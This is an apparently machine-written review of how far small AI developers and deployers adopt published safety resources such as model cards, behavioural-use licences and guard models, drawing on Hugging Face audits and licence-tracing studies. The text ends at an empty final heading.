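# Do small AI developers and deployers use published safety tools?

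## What is published, for whom, and what counts as adoption

Published safety resources are documents, licence texts, models and programs that AI laboratories, online platforms, public bodies and researchers release for free to make other people's AI systems less harmful. A laboratory with hundreds of staff can produce its own, so the free versions matter most to small developers, meaning individuals, academic groups, start-ups and small companies that train or adapt models without a dedicated safety team. They also matter to deployers, the people and organisations that put a model, usually someone else's, into a product or service. A firm can be both a developer and a deployer.

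Some publishers explicitly target these users. ROOST is a $27 million non-profit that OpenAI, Google, Discord and Roblox formed in February 2025. It shares moderation software, policy templates and test data so that smaller platforms don't have to start from nothing, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*. It is harder to establish whether smaller platforms use the material, partly because "use" can mean several things.

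### Four families of resource

A model card is a short document that accompanies a model and covers its uses, training, evaluation, limits and risks. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. Their version is one or two pages long and has nine sections: model details, intended use, factors, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. They worried mainly about models that work worse for some people than for others, so they wanted test results split by characteristics such as age, sex and skin type, and by combinations of these. They wrote for engineers choosing a model, but also for policymakers and people affected by a model's output.

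Hugging Face, the largest model hub (a site where people upload and download models), turned the proposal into a form. Its *Annotated Model Card Template* has fields for the developer, the funder, the licence and foreseeable misuse, plus an optional assessment of societal impact. According to the instructions, a complete card needs input from a developer, a project organiser and a "sociotechnic", someone such as a lawyer or ethicist who can analyse how technology and society interact. One person may hold more than one role, but the sections on bias and risk depend on the sociotechnic, the role a three-person start-up is least likely to have. Hugging Face's *Model Card Guidebook* adds a tool for making cards without programming. A system card is a longer document on a deployed system, including its safety tests and safeguards. Hugging Face's *The Landscape of ML Documentation Tools* classes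 system cards separately from model cards because a system may combine several models with other software.

Usage policies are a provider's rules on what people may do with its model or service. In *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, Klyman (2024) collected the policies of 30 developers and found 127 distinct restrictions. Anthropic prohibited 69 uses, while the start-up Writer prohibited 14. Unlike a model card's list of unsuitable uses, these rules are legally binding, because developers write them into their terms of service or a licence.

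A behavioural-use licence serves a similar purpose for models that people can download. It forbids listed uses and requires anyone who passes the model on, or builds another model from it, to impose the same bans. The best-known family is RAIL, short for Responsible AI Licence. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of BLOOM, a multilingual language model whose RAIL licence permits derivatives but forbids, among other things, spreading verifiably false information and predicting whether a person will commit a crime. The model's owner has to enforce the licence through the courts, as *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020) acknowledged when the idea was new. A small developer can therefore probably seldom afford to enforce one.

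Safety classifiers, also called guard models, are separate models that label a prompt or a reply as safe or unsafe. Meta's Llama Guard is the usual example. A guardrail framework, such as NeMo Guardrails, is software that runs checks before and after each call to a model, often using a safety classifier.

The remaining family of tools is for red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail or cause harm to find weaknesses before release. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) lists the free tools, including PyRIT, an open framework that automates the search for security and safety faults. It also cites guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that describes common attacks and ways to reduce the damage.

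### How a safety classifier works in an application

When a user sends a message to a chatbot that uses Llama Guard, the application checks it before passing it to the chatbot's own model. It gives the classifier an input with four parts: an instruction to judge either the user's words or the chatbot's, a numbered list of hazard categories with descriptions, the conversation so far, and the required form of the answer. The classifier is itself a language model, a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 trained on prompts and replies that Meta's red team had labelled (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023, *Llama Guard*). It outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and, for unsafe text, the codes of the categories the text violates. Developers can also use the probability of that first word as a score and set a stricter or looser threshold. If the message passes, the chatbot's model writes a reply, and the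 application runs the classifier on the reply too.

The second check, on the chatbot's answer, catches problems that a filter on prompts alone would miss. In an example from Inan and colleagues, a user asks a safe question, how to buy a tiger in America, and the chatbot suggests stealing one from a zoo, which falls under criminal planning.

An application needs code to act on a classifier's verdict by blocking the text, editing it, or letting it through. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), the technical report on a newer guard model, adds the options of logging a request or escalating it for review. The choice matters because classifiers make mistakes. The smaller HaloGuard model wrongly flags 4.3% of harmless prompts and misses 9.5% of harmful ones, averaged over seven benchmarks. Suppose a chatbot receives 10,000 prompts a day, of which 100 are harmful. At those rates, the classifier catches about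 90 of the harmful prompts and flags about 426 harmless ones, so more than four in five flags are mistakes. Everyday prompts may well be easier to judge than benchmark prompts, which would improve the ratio. Still, blocking every flagged message will annoy many customers, while only logging them lets the harmful ones through.

Developers can also change the list of hazards. The *Llama Guard* page in Mozilla.ai's documentation describes a ready-made wrapper that supplies 14 standard categories from MLCommons, an industry benchmarking group. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announced free models that instead apply a written policy that the developer supplies at the time of use. Somebody has to write that policy, and OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) says even experienced teams often struggle to turn safety goals into precise rules. It offers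 six prewritten policies for products with teenage users as a starting point. Most guard models also need a graphics processor to run at usable speed, according to *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026).

### Who can apply what

Many AI products reach users through a chain of base model, derivative model and application. A base model is one that others build on. Developers make a derivative model from it by fine-tuning it (training it further on new data), merging it with other models, or compressing it to run on cheaper hardware.

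| Step | Who usually acts | What they could apply |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Large laboratory or research group | Model card; usage policy or behavioural-use licence; red-teaming before release |
| Derivative model | Small developer | A model card of its own; the base model's restrictions, passed on; fresh red-teaming, since further training can change behaviour |
| Application | Deployer | Usage policy for its customers; safety classifier and guardrail framework; red-teaming of the whole product |
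| User | Customer or member of the public | Nothing to install; can read the card or policy and report problems |

Whether developers inherit restrictions on use depends on the model they start from and its licence. Those who fine-tune Llama or Google's Gemma inherit a list of forbidden uses. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (2025) points out that open-source licences contain no behavioural clauses, so developers who start from Qwen, Mistral, Granite or Phi models under those licences inherit no such list.

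For deployers, the larger divide is between renting access to a model and downloading one. A provider that offers its model through an API (a programming interface to a model on the provider's servers) can apply safeguards to every call without the deployer writing any code for them. François and colleagues observe that most closed models available this way include some built-in protection, such as filters on input and output. Under its *Usage Policy*, Anthropic monitors use, blocks some outputs in real time, and may throttle or suspend customers it suspects of violations.

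A deployer has to build or staff the safeguards specific to its own product. Anthropic requires deployers to tell users of a public-facing chatbot that they are dealing with AI, at least at the start of each session or in the interface. A qualified person must review advice on, for example, a user's medical treatment or a specific legal matter before the user receives it. Products for children have extra rules, and deployers are responsible for what their agents do.

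A deployer who downloads a model starts with less protection. The model may still refuse some requests because of its training, but it comes with no monitoring or filter around it. Meta states in its Llama 4 model card, which ConductAtlas reproduces, that it did not design the models to be deployed in isolation and that developers should add protections such as Llama Guard. It is less clear what deployers start with when they rent a model through a cloud company or other intermediary. Those companies often sign custom contracts with the developer, and Klyman found it unclear how far such contracts alter the developer's usage policy.

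### Levels of adoption

Since a resource can be in a firm's hands without doing anything, it helps to separate six levels.

1. Known: someone at the firm has heard of the resource. Surveys and interviews can establish this.
2. Present: a card, licence, policy or software package exists in the firm's files. Counts on model hubs and searches of public code pick this up.
3. Filled in or configured: someone has completed the sections of the document or set up the tool. For model cards the usual measure is the fill rate, the share of cards in which a given section has content, and *What's documented in AI?* (2024) examined some 32,000 cards.
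4. Substantive: the content or settings fit this particular model or product. Somebody has to read them to find out.
5. Running: the safeguard operates in the product that customers use. Outsiders can sometimes detect it by testing the product.
6. Effective: harm is rarer than it would be without the resource. Only a comparison can show that.

Whether a company counts as an adopter of model cards depends on the measure. Hearthline, an invented company with five staff, sells letting agents a chatbot for tenants and flat-hunters. It fine-tunes an open model and uploads it to Hugging Face, where a model card is the repository's README file. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* explains that many software libraries add information to this file automatically, so the upload has a card. A count of models with cards would include Hearthline as an adopter, but an audit of which sections are filled in would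 not, because the section on bias and risks is blank. If a founder then typed "may produce biased output" in that section, Hearthline would pass the audit, though readers would have learned nothing about this chatbot.

The same happens with its safety classifier. A code search would find Llama Guard, with its 14 default categories, in Hearthline's public code. None of those categories closely matches the chatbot's most likely offence, which is steering families with children away from certain flats. The engineer also switched the classifier off in the live product after complaints about slow replies, but left the code in place. Even if he switched it back on, it might catch little, because many of the tenants write in Polish and, according to François and colleagues, existing filters concentrate on English.

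Red-teaming can be just as superficial. In a discussion of AI agents, François and colleagues warn that developers have an incentive to run simple tests that reveal only easily fixed problems.

A firm can meet a higher level without meeting the lower ones. If Hearthline had rented a closed model through an API, the provider's filter might be running in its product even though nobody at the firm had heard of a safety classifier. A tester would find a working safeguard and could easily assume, wrongly, that Hearthline had chosen to use it.

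### The trouble with "small"

Hardly any adoption data record firm size. For their study of licences, McDuff and colleagues could use Hugging Face's records of each model's licence, field of application, creation date and number of downloads. The site also shows likes and the account name. The model card template has lines for who developed, funded and shared a model, but none for headcount, revenue or whether anyone works on safety.

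Researchers therefore fall back on proxies for developer size, all of which can mislead. Downloads measure popularity, and a hobbyist's compressed copy of a famous model can get more of them than a corporation's research release. An organisation's account may belong to a multinational, a university group or two friends. Building on an existing model is a fair hint that a developer is small, but large companies fine-tune models too, and the field that names the base model is optional. Even when an author describes a developer as small, the word is relative. Klyman counts Reka and Writer among the "smaller startups", which is reasonable in comparison with Google, but both had trained their own foundation models, which was far beyond Hearthline's means.

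Measured adoption also depends on the unit counted. In 2022, when its hub held 101,041 models, Hugging Face noticed that the 200 most popular accounted for most downloads. If only those 200 had a safety feature, over 99% of models would lack it, but its download-weighted coverage, the share of downloads that go to models with the feature, would be high. Download-weighted coverage is useful for estimating what users are exposed to, but it is a poor measure of adoption by small developers, whose models are mostly among the less downloaded. Deployers are even harder to find, because a firm that only calls an API doesn't need to upload a model and so may not appear in a hub's records.

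## What counts of model cards on Hugging Face show

Model cards are the easiest published safety resource to count, because anyone can download the card of every public model on Hugging Face. Repeated audits since 2022 have found that anywhere from 0.3% to 75% of cards address risks, ethics or limitations. The results vary mostly because the audits used different methods. Allowing for those differences, they broadly agree that a growing majority of models have a card, but hardly any cards include a discussion of risk written for that particular model.

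### The first audits, in 2022

*The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (Lang Oreamuno, Khan and colleagues, 2023) found that 21,902 of the 55,280 models on Hugging Face on 4 July 2022, or 39.6%, had a model card that wasn't empty. Two of the researchers sorted the sections of a random sample of 378 cards by hand. They compared each heading with the original model card standard and checked whether the text underneath matched it.

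Nearly all the cards (93.7%) gave some details of the model, and more than half had headings for training data (57.7%) and intended use (52.4%). But the intended-use section was blank in 31% of all cards, more than half of those that had one, and the training-data section was blank in 30.2%. Sections on ethical considerations and on caveats and recommendations each appeared in only one card (0.3%). The researchers single out a model that generates tweets in the style of Mike Pence, the former US vice-president. Its card had neither section, so a company that used the model in a product would have had no warning of possible legal trouble.

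On 1 October 2022, Hugging Face held 74,970 models from 20,455 accounts. *What's documented in AI?* found cards for 32,111 of them. The paper reports this as 44.2% of models, but its counts work out to 42.8%. The cards came from 6,392 accounts, so only 31% of accounts had published one.

This second team used keywords to detect which sections each card contained. Training details appeared in 74.3% of cards, limitations in 17.4%, evaluation in 15.4% and environmental impact in 2.0%. About 7.5% of all models on the hub, including those without cards, had a limitations section.

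The team also sorted the completed sections by topic. Of the limitations sections, 30.1% discussed problems with the data, such as bias or narrow coverage, and 27.2% discussed the model itself, including technical limits such as the maximum length of text it can process. Disclaimers appeared in 11.6%, for instance that a medical model is not a diagnostic tool. Only 8.1% of the sections on uses described uses to avoid. Evaluation sections tended to give one score for a whole test set, although Mitchell and colleagues had designed the model card largely to show how results differ between groups of people.

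### From 765,973 repositories to 2,672 risk sections

By July 2024 the hub was ten times as large. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) used a snapshot from that month and, unlike the 2022 audits, examined what the risk sections contained. The researchers searched every card for sections on risks, limitations, bias, ethical considerations, out-of-scope uses, misuse, responsibility or safety, then used GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, to extract each risk mentioned in them. On a test sample of 50 cards, GPT-4o's output agreed with human annotators 90% of the time. Where several cards had the same risk text, the researchers kept only the most downloaded one.

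| Step | Models left | Share of previous step | Share of all repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model repositories | 765,973 | | 100% |
| With a model card | 461,181 | 60.2% | 60.2% |
| Card has a risk-related section | 64,116 | 13.9% | 8.4% |
| Section has real risk content | 9,668 | 15.1% | 1.3% |
| Content is unique | 2,672 | 27.6% | 0.35% |

The fourth row matters most for measuring adoption. Of the 64,116 cards with a risk-related section, 54,448 had no substantive information in it. In 52,983 cases the developer had left Hugging Face's default template unchanged. The template includes a risk heading and a request for details, so a keyword search finds a risk section even if the developer wrote nothing about risk. Counting by keyword alone would put risk reporting at 13.9% of cards, more than six times the 2.1% that had substantive information.

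The step from 9,668 to 2,672 is harsher, and whether it is fair depends on what the count is for. The 9,668 figure is better for judging what users can learn from a card. Someone who compresses a well-known model and copies its risk section still gives users useful information, since most of the original's faults will remain. But a developer who fine-tunes a model can change its behaviour, and a copied section covers only the base model's. The 2,672 cards with their own text are therefore a closer guide to how many developers thought about the risks of what they had made. Even this figure is approximate, because the researchers kept one card for each repeated text, and that card's developer may not have written it.

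The 0.35% figure is also not the share of responsible developers, because much of what people upload to the hub attracts almost no interest. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning From the Best*, crawled 2.67 million repositories on 28 February 2026 and looked for models popular enough to study. Of the 967,002 that dated from before September 2025 and were at least 300 MiB, only 66,909 had two or more likes. A missing risk section on a student's abandoned experiment does little harm, but a count of all repositories gives it the same weight as a missing section on a model that thousands of firms use.

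The risk sections with real content are often vague. Rao and colleagues found entries such as "makes mistakes" and "increases risk to users if used irresponsibly", which could apply to any model. Other entries were specific enough to act on. Some developers named a type of input or a classification label that their model handled badly, and one reported "biases toward anime female characters".

Developers also rarely mentioned malicious use. It made up 4% of the risks they listed, compared with 44% for bias and toxic content and 37% for failures or limits of the model. Yet malicious use accounted for over 22% of the harms in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures that held 869 incidents at the time. The comparison is rough because the database relies on news reports and the researchers counted copied risk sections each time they appeared. One developer of a text-to-video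 model listed the risk "outputs realistic faces", which does little to warn deployers that fraudsters might use the product for deepfake scams.

### More cards, but more of them automatic

The share of Hugging Face models with a card rose from 39.6% in July 2022 to 60.2% two years later. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) reports a share of 67.0% among 1.86 million models. However, having a card does not by itself count as adoption.

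Rao and colleagues applied the same method to the October 2022 and 2024 snapshots, and their figures imply that the share of all cards with real risk content fell from 13–16% to 2.1%. The 2022 share is a range because their paper gives two figures for the number of cards with a risk-related section at that date, 5,546 and 4,546. On either figure, only 367 of the sections lacked risk information. The number of cards with real risk content did grow, perhaps doubling, but the total number of cards grew fourteenfold.

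Cards with unique risk text were rare at both dates. There were 322 in 2022, or 0.43% of all models, and 2,672 in 2024, or 0.35%. The share fell slightly, but the main change was that tens of thousands of cards with blank risk sections had appeared by 2024.

Rao and colleagues suspect that the proportion of completed sections fell because many newer models derive from well-known base models and reuse their text. Reuse would explain the copies but not the 52,983 untouched templates, which more likely come from software that adds a template when a developer uploads a model.

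Family trees of models provide some support for this. Laufer and colleagues built them from the hub's records by linking each derivative model to its parent. Derivatives nearly always had a card, and most of the models without one had no recorded relatives. But a derivative's card was on average about half as long as its parent's, or roughly 5,000 characters shorter. About 30% of derivatives had a card containing the words "automatically generated" or "generated automatically". The phrase appeared on fine-tuned models and adapters (small add-ons that change a model's behaviour) but not on merged or compressed ones, which suggests that common fine-tuning software adds it.

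Building on an existing model is a fair hint that a developer is small, so these findings suggest that small developers do publish cards, partly because their software generates them, and that the cards tend to be short. A short card isn't necessarily bad, since it may link to the parent model's card and list only what has changed. A few very long cards may also account for part of the average drop in length. The mean length in the dataset was 436 words, the median was 238, and the longest card had about 2.8 million.

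In the October 2022 data, 542 of the 639 sections on environmental impact matched text generated by two Hugging Face tools, AutoNLP and AutoTrain, which record a model's estimated carbon emissions during training. Without those tools almost no card would have had such a section, and *What's documented in AI?* presents them as useful for that reason. Software can log training settings and emissions automatically, but a person has to work out who might misuse a model or whom it might treat unfairly. This probably explains much of the gap between the 74.3% of cards that gave training details and the 17.4% that gave limitations. It also fits the trend at the time, when cards were becoming more likely to include sections on training and environmental impact and less likely to include the others.

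### Popular models and the rest

The most downloaded models have more complete cards. In October 2022, 39% of the top 100 cards covered limitations, compared with 17.4% of all cards, and 47% covered evaluation, compared with 15.4%. The top 100 cards averaged 521 words, compared with 191 for all cards. The shares that included training details were closer (81% and 74.3%), so the gap was mainly in the sections that require judgement or extra testing. Popular datasets are also better documented. According to *Navigating Dataset Documentation in ML*, 86.0% of the 100 most downloaded datasets on Hugging Face had every suggested section completed, compared with 7.9% of datasets with no downloads.

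The difference in documentation may be concentrated among the most downloaded models. When Lang Oreamuno and colleagues compared the more downloaded half of the cards with the less downloaded half, they found mostly moderate differences. Wu and colleagues also found overlap in 2026. The most downloaded tenth of their 66,909 models had cards with a median of 451 words, against 234 for the bottom 80%, but the effect counted as small because so many models in the two groups had cards of similar length. They did not measure risk sections across the whole dataset, but a keyword check of 18 popular cards found something on intended use, limitations, risk or misuse in 12. These figures don't show whether good cards attract users or popular models attract careful documentation. The October 2022 audit tried to answer that question with an experiment.

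Popular models do not always have thorough cards. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models as of 11 January 2026. All but two had a card, and 75.2% of the models had cards containing at least one word from a list of safety-related terms. Only 21.2% had a usage policy that the researchers could find through the card or licence. Among these 500 models, downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how many governance-related terms a card contained. The publisher mattered more. Cards from Meta and Google contained many such terms, while those for Alibaba's Qwen models, which made up about a fifth of the 500, contained few. Alibaba is a large company, so small size is not the only reason for thin documentation.

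This doesn't contradict the earlier findings, because every model in the sample was extremely popular. Comparing the tenth most downloaded model with the four-hundredth shows little about how either differs from an ordinary upload.

*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) covers the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads from an initial set of 2.94 million. An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable inventory of a model's origins, data, licence and documented risks. The study used a free tool that builds this inventory from each model's card and other public information. The tool found a licence for 73.1% of the models, a named dataset for 39.4%, technical limitations for 16.7% and a safety-risk assessment for 9.8%.

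Erfan and colleagues also compared models that come with a research paper and a named dataset against models with neither. Of the models with both, 49.0% had documented limitations, compared with 7.2% of those with neither. Among the 18,667 models that also had no licence, 2.9% had documented limitations and 1.3% had a safety-risk assessment. A linked paper suggests that a research group or company laboratory was involved, so these figures suggest that informal developers document risk least. The evidence is only suggestive because a two-person start-up can publish a paper and a large firm can upload a model without one.

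Some of the results probably reflect the tool's errors more than the cards' contents. The tool found no statement of intended use or ethical considerations for any of the 97,940 models, but other audits have found many sections on intended use. Wu and colleagues, for example, describe one on the card of Stable Diffusion v1-4, a well-known image generator. The tool also rated only 211 models as having a meaningful description, which is hard to believe for the same reason. The figures for limitations and safety risks may therefore be too low, although they may also include vague statements that a human reader would discount.

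An earlier study, *How do Hugging Face Models Document Datasets, Bias, and Licenses?* (Pepe, Nardone and colleagues, 2024), found limited information on all three subjects, according to the summary by Erfan and colleagues. It also found several possible licence violations in software projects that used the models, so missing information may already have had consequences for deployers. *Datasets, bias, licenses, and terms of use* (Pepe, Nardone and colleagues, 2026) extended the research to changes over time.

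Only one of the audits compares large and small providers directly. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) scored the documentation of 50 models out of 100 points. For each item on a checklist, a program searched the web for evidence, and three language models voted on whether the provider had covered the item in detail, mentioned it or left it out. xAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Meta scored about 80%, while smaller providers scored between 40% and 65%.

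That gap is in the expected direction, but the scoring exaggerates it. Safety tests and critical risks make up 45 of the 100 points, including five for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and five for cyber risks. The 50 models included vision systems, and the developer of an ordinary image classifier would lose points for not reporting tests it had no reason to run. The 50 also probably don't include a model from a developer as small as Hearthline, the invented firm with the tenant chatbot.

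Wu and colleagues came close to a better measure when they labelled each account by the badge on its Hugging Face profile, such as company, university or non-profit. About two-thirds of the models in their main comparison came from accounts in the default category, "organization or individual", which could include almost anyone. They tested how well the labels predicted popularity but did not report what each group's cards contained.

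### Why the percentages disagree

The table sets out the audits that measured how many models have cards or what the cards contain.

| Data from | Audit | What it examined | Models with a card | Risks, ethics or limitations | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | Lang Oreamuno and colleagues | 55,280 models; 378 cards in detail | 39.6% | Ethical considerations: 0.3% of cards | Sorting by hand |
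| October 2022 | *What's documented in AI?* | 74,970 models | 42.8% | Limitations: 17.4% of cards | Keywords |
| July 2024 | Rao and colleagues | 765,973 models | 60.2% | Any risk section: 13.9% of cards; real content: 2.1% | Keywords, then a language model |
| Published 2025 | Laufer and colleagues | 1.86 million models | 67.0% | Not measured | Card length and wording |
| Published 2025 | Mamirov and colleagues | 100 cards | All, by design | Safety evaluation: about 65% of cards | Grading for depth |
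| January 2026 | Chae and colleagues | 500 most downloaded models | 99.6% | Any safety term: 75.2% of models | Keywords |
| 2026 | Erfan and colleagues | 97,940 models with over 100 downloads | Not reported | Limitations: 16.7%; safety risks: 9.8% of models | Extraction tool |

The reported shares differ partly because some studies divide by the number of model cards and others by the number of models. In the July 2024 data, the 64,116 cards with a risk-related section are 13.9% of cards but 8.4% of models. Comparing one study's share of cards with another's share of models would therefore show a difference even if nothing had changed.

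The choice of models makes a bigger difference. The 75.2% figure comes from the 500 most downloaded models on a hub with more than two million. The 100 cards Mamirov and colleagues sampled must also have been far from typical, since more than 90% reported evaluation metrics, while 15.4% of all cards had an evaluation section in 2022. Even so, Mamirov and colleagues judged that the cards often mentioned safety, bias and limitations but rarely discussed them in depth. The restriction to models with more than 100 downloads, which removed about 97% of the hub, shifts the results in the same direction, but less.

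The audits also measured different things. A note that a model accepts at most 1,024 tokens counts as a limitation but is unrelated to ethics. A model card that warns about bias under the heading "Intended use" might turn up in a keyword search for limitations but have no section on ethical considerations. This difference is probably the main reason two audits three months apart produced figures of 17.4% and 0.3%.

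The counts also depend on who or what judged the text. Keyword searches pick up blank templates, as the July 2024 data showed, and can match words used in an unrelated sense. Chae and colleagues found terms associated with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks for 256 of their 500 models, but terms associated with harmful bias for only 183. Bias is by far the more common topic in the risk sections that Rao and colleagues analysed, so some of the 256 matches may have come from words unrelated to these risks. People make fewer such mistakes, but they can read only a few hundred cards, and a sample of 378 has too few examples of anything rare. Language models can now read every card, provided that somebody checks a sample of their answers, as Rao and colleagues did.

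How a small developer's card is counted depends heavily on the method. Hearthline's card has a blank section on bias and risks. The July 2024 keyword search would have included it among the 64,116 cards with a risk-related section, but the next step would have removed it. If the model had 80 downloads and one like, neither Erfan and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues would have examined the card.

The best estimate is that between 1% and 2% of ordinary models on the hub have a card with real risk content, though this rests on data from July 2024. For models with at least some reuse, the 2026 figures of about one in six for limitations and one in ten for safety risks are more relevant, although the doubts about the tool still apply. Those models are more popular than most of what small developers publish, so the rate for small developers is probably lower.

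### Whether anyone ran the tests or read the card

A developer can write that a model passed its safety tests without having run any, and counting cards would not reveal this. Many cards also lack the detail another developer would need to check the claim by repeating the tests. Chae and colleagues found that safety sections frequently relied on general warnings, such as that the model "may generate harmful content", and left out which tests the developer had run, how the model had failed and under what kind of attack.

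High completeness scores can mislead for the same reason. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which proposes standard reports on AI tests, scores how completely a test's public documentation covers the expected points. The paper warns that the score measures the reporting, not the rigour of the test, and that developers may present a high score as proof of quality. The risk would grow if customers or regulators began to reward complete cards, because filling in a form takes less work than testing a model.

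A poor card is also weak evidence that a developer did little testing. A small team may have tested its model carefully and never written up the results, or it may have put them in a paper or on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. Lang Oreamuno and colleagues acknowledge that they did not count documentation on other platforms. Mamirov and colleagues partly addressed this by searching the web for each of their 50 models, but a search cannot find unpublished results.

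It is harder still to establish whether anyone reads the cards. Download counts don't show this, because software can fetch a model without anyone opening its page. Discussions on the hub offer some indirect evidence. *When Models Meet Users* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) classified a sample of 662 discussion threads about 38 widely discussed models. Documentation and tutorials came up 72 times, access or licensing 137 times, and bias and content moderation four times. Users evidently look for documentation, mostly to get a model working, and seldom ask in public about the subjects the risk section is meant to cover. But people post when they are stuck, and a deployer who read about a model's limitations and chose a different model would have had no reason to start a thread.

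## Whether usage restrictions survive from model to application

A behavioural-use licence has to reach people further downstream than a model card does, because the person who misuses a model may be several steps removed from the laboratory that released it. Researchers who traced these licences into public code found almost no sign of them in the final applications. This is weaker evidence that licences were broken than it appears, although a separate audit suggests that licence texts of any kind seldom reach applications.

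### How the terms should travel

A behavioural-use licence lists banned uses and requires licensees to pass the list on. McDuff and colleagues sorted 77 clauses from seven licences into 22 bans. Nearly all the licences covered discrimination, disinformation and illegal activity, and some covered medical advice or weapons. The clauses tend to be short and broad. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence*, a 2025 follow-up by McDuff and three colleagues, gives the example of a clause from BigScience, the research project behind BLOOM, that forbids using the model "to defame, disparage or otherwise harass others".

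All seven licences require the bans to be passed on, but Meta also sets other conditions. According to *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), anyone who redistributes Llama 4 must supply a copy of the licence agreement and display the words "Built with Llama", and the name of any derivative model must begin with "Llama".

The penalty for a breach is usually loss of the licence. Under a model licence that Chae and colleagues drafted, a user who seriously breaches the terms can lose the licence immediately and must then stop using and distributing both the model and anything built from it.

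If Hearthline, the invented firm with the tenant chatbot, had fine-tuned BLOOM, it would have to attach BigScience's bans to its own model and to the terms on which letting agents use the chatbot. One ban covers predicting whether a person will commit fraud. An agent who used the chatbot to guess which applicants were likely fraudsters would be breaking that rule, even if the agent had never heard of BigScience. But if Hearthline had left the bans out of its terms, the agent would not have agreed to them.

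### How many models have such a licence

McDuff and colleagues found RAIL licences on 24.0% of licensed models in January 2024, and the 2025 follow-up reported 12.1%. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) found machine-learning licences, a wider category, on 19.0% of licensed models. Most of the difference between these figures comes from what each team counted.

| Data from | Source | Models with a licence | Licences counted | Number | Share of licensed models | Share of all models |
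|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | McDuff and colleagues | 174,163 | RAIL | 41,700 | 24.0% | Not reported |
| 2025 | *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* | Almost 650,000 | Probably RAIL only | About 78,000 | 12.1% | About 4.6% |
| April 2025 | Jewitt and colleagues | 605,367 | RAIL, Llama and similar | 114,797 | 19.0% | 7.1% |

The follow-up describes its 12.1% as a share of "models", but the figure must be a share of licensed models, because the follow-up also reports open-source licences on 61.5% of models. Only about 38% of the hub's 1.7 million models had any licence.

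The remaining difference probably comes from whether Llama and Gemma licences were counted. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) describes Hugging Face's separate licence tags for these models and for the RAIL family. Jewitt and colleagues counted both kinds. The follow-up's 12.1% would make sense if it covered only RAIL tags, although its stated policy was to group all licences with behavioural clauses together.

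The fairest comparison over time counts the 3,566 models under the Llama 2 licence with the RAIL models, which puts the share with use restrictions at 26.0% in January 2024. Fifteen months later the share was 19.0%, or 21.9% excluding models whose licence Jewitt and colleagues could not classify. The number of models with use restrictions had more than doubled, but the number under other licences had grown faster. Some publishers had changed their minds about restrictions. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, put them on its V3 model but released R1 under the MIT licence, which has none.

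These totals are also weak evidence of how many small developers chose to restrict misuse. McDuff and colleagues attribute the growth largely to a few famous projects and the models derived from them. Image generators were the most common type of model under these licences because Stable Diffusion had one. A hobbyist who fine-tunes Stable Diffusion may keep its licence, as required, without ever having read it.

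Use of a free licence generator better shows how often people deliberately choose restrictions. The generator offers ten compulsory bans and 15 optional ones, and people used it to create 308 licences in its first 14 months. Many of them came from universities or smaller organisations. The tool probably meets a need. One adopter, a researcher and entrepreneur, told McDuff and colleagues that licensing was "not our expertise, and would have required resources that we didn't have". Still, 308 is a tiny number compared with the tens of thousands of models whose developers could keep an existing licence.

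### Tracing licences into applications

Jewitt and colleagues studied what happens to a model's licence when someone builds software on the model. They selected the 9,112 models with more than 20 likes from the records of 1,627,519 models on Hugging Face. They then searched public Python files on GitHub for each model's full name. The search returned about 1.16 million files from 136,375 project repositories.

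A model's name can appear in a comment even if the software doesn't use the model. The researchers therefore had a program analyse each file's structure to separate working code from comments, then search the code for any of about 11,000 known ways to load or run a model. This confirmed that projects were using 6,999 of the models. The paper gives the same number of repositories before and after the check, so it is unclear how many false matches the check removed. In a later audit by the same group, a similar check removed 14% of repositories.

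Finally, the researchers ran a licence scanner over the licence and notice files in each repository. They grouped the licences by the obligations they impose and compared the model's group with the repository's.

Of the 362,424 links between a model and a repository for which both licences could be classified, 128,568 (35.5%) led to a repository whose licence dropped terms that the model's licence imposed. In 109,214 of these, the model had a machine-learning licence and the repository had a permissive one such as MIT, which lets people do almost anything with the code. Most of the others involved models that were free for non-commercial use only. Repositories kept a machine-learning licence in 0.4% of cases. Laufer and colleagues found a similar drift towards permissive licences among models derived from other models.

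The researchers also built a tool that recommends licences. For 86.4% of the conflicts, it found at least one licence that the repository could have used without contradicting the model's. They conclude that most conflicts come from a poor choice of licence, and that software could fix them. This would help developers avoid legal disputes, but changing a repository's licence does not by itself make anyone read or obey the restrictions.

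Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust the Label*, traced licences again, this time for models that declare their training data. Machine-learning licences survived in 4.2% of cases and were replaced by permissive ones in 77.9%. For example, of the 321 applications with a known licence that used StarCoder, a code-writing model with a RAIL licence, 314 had dropped the StarCoder terms from their labels. The two studies selected models differently, so the increase from the earlier 0.4% to 4.2% is not evidence of progress.

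### What a permissive label proves

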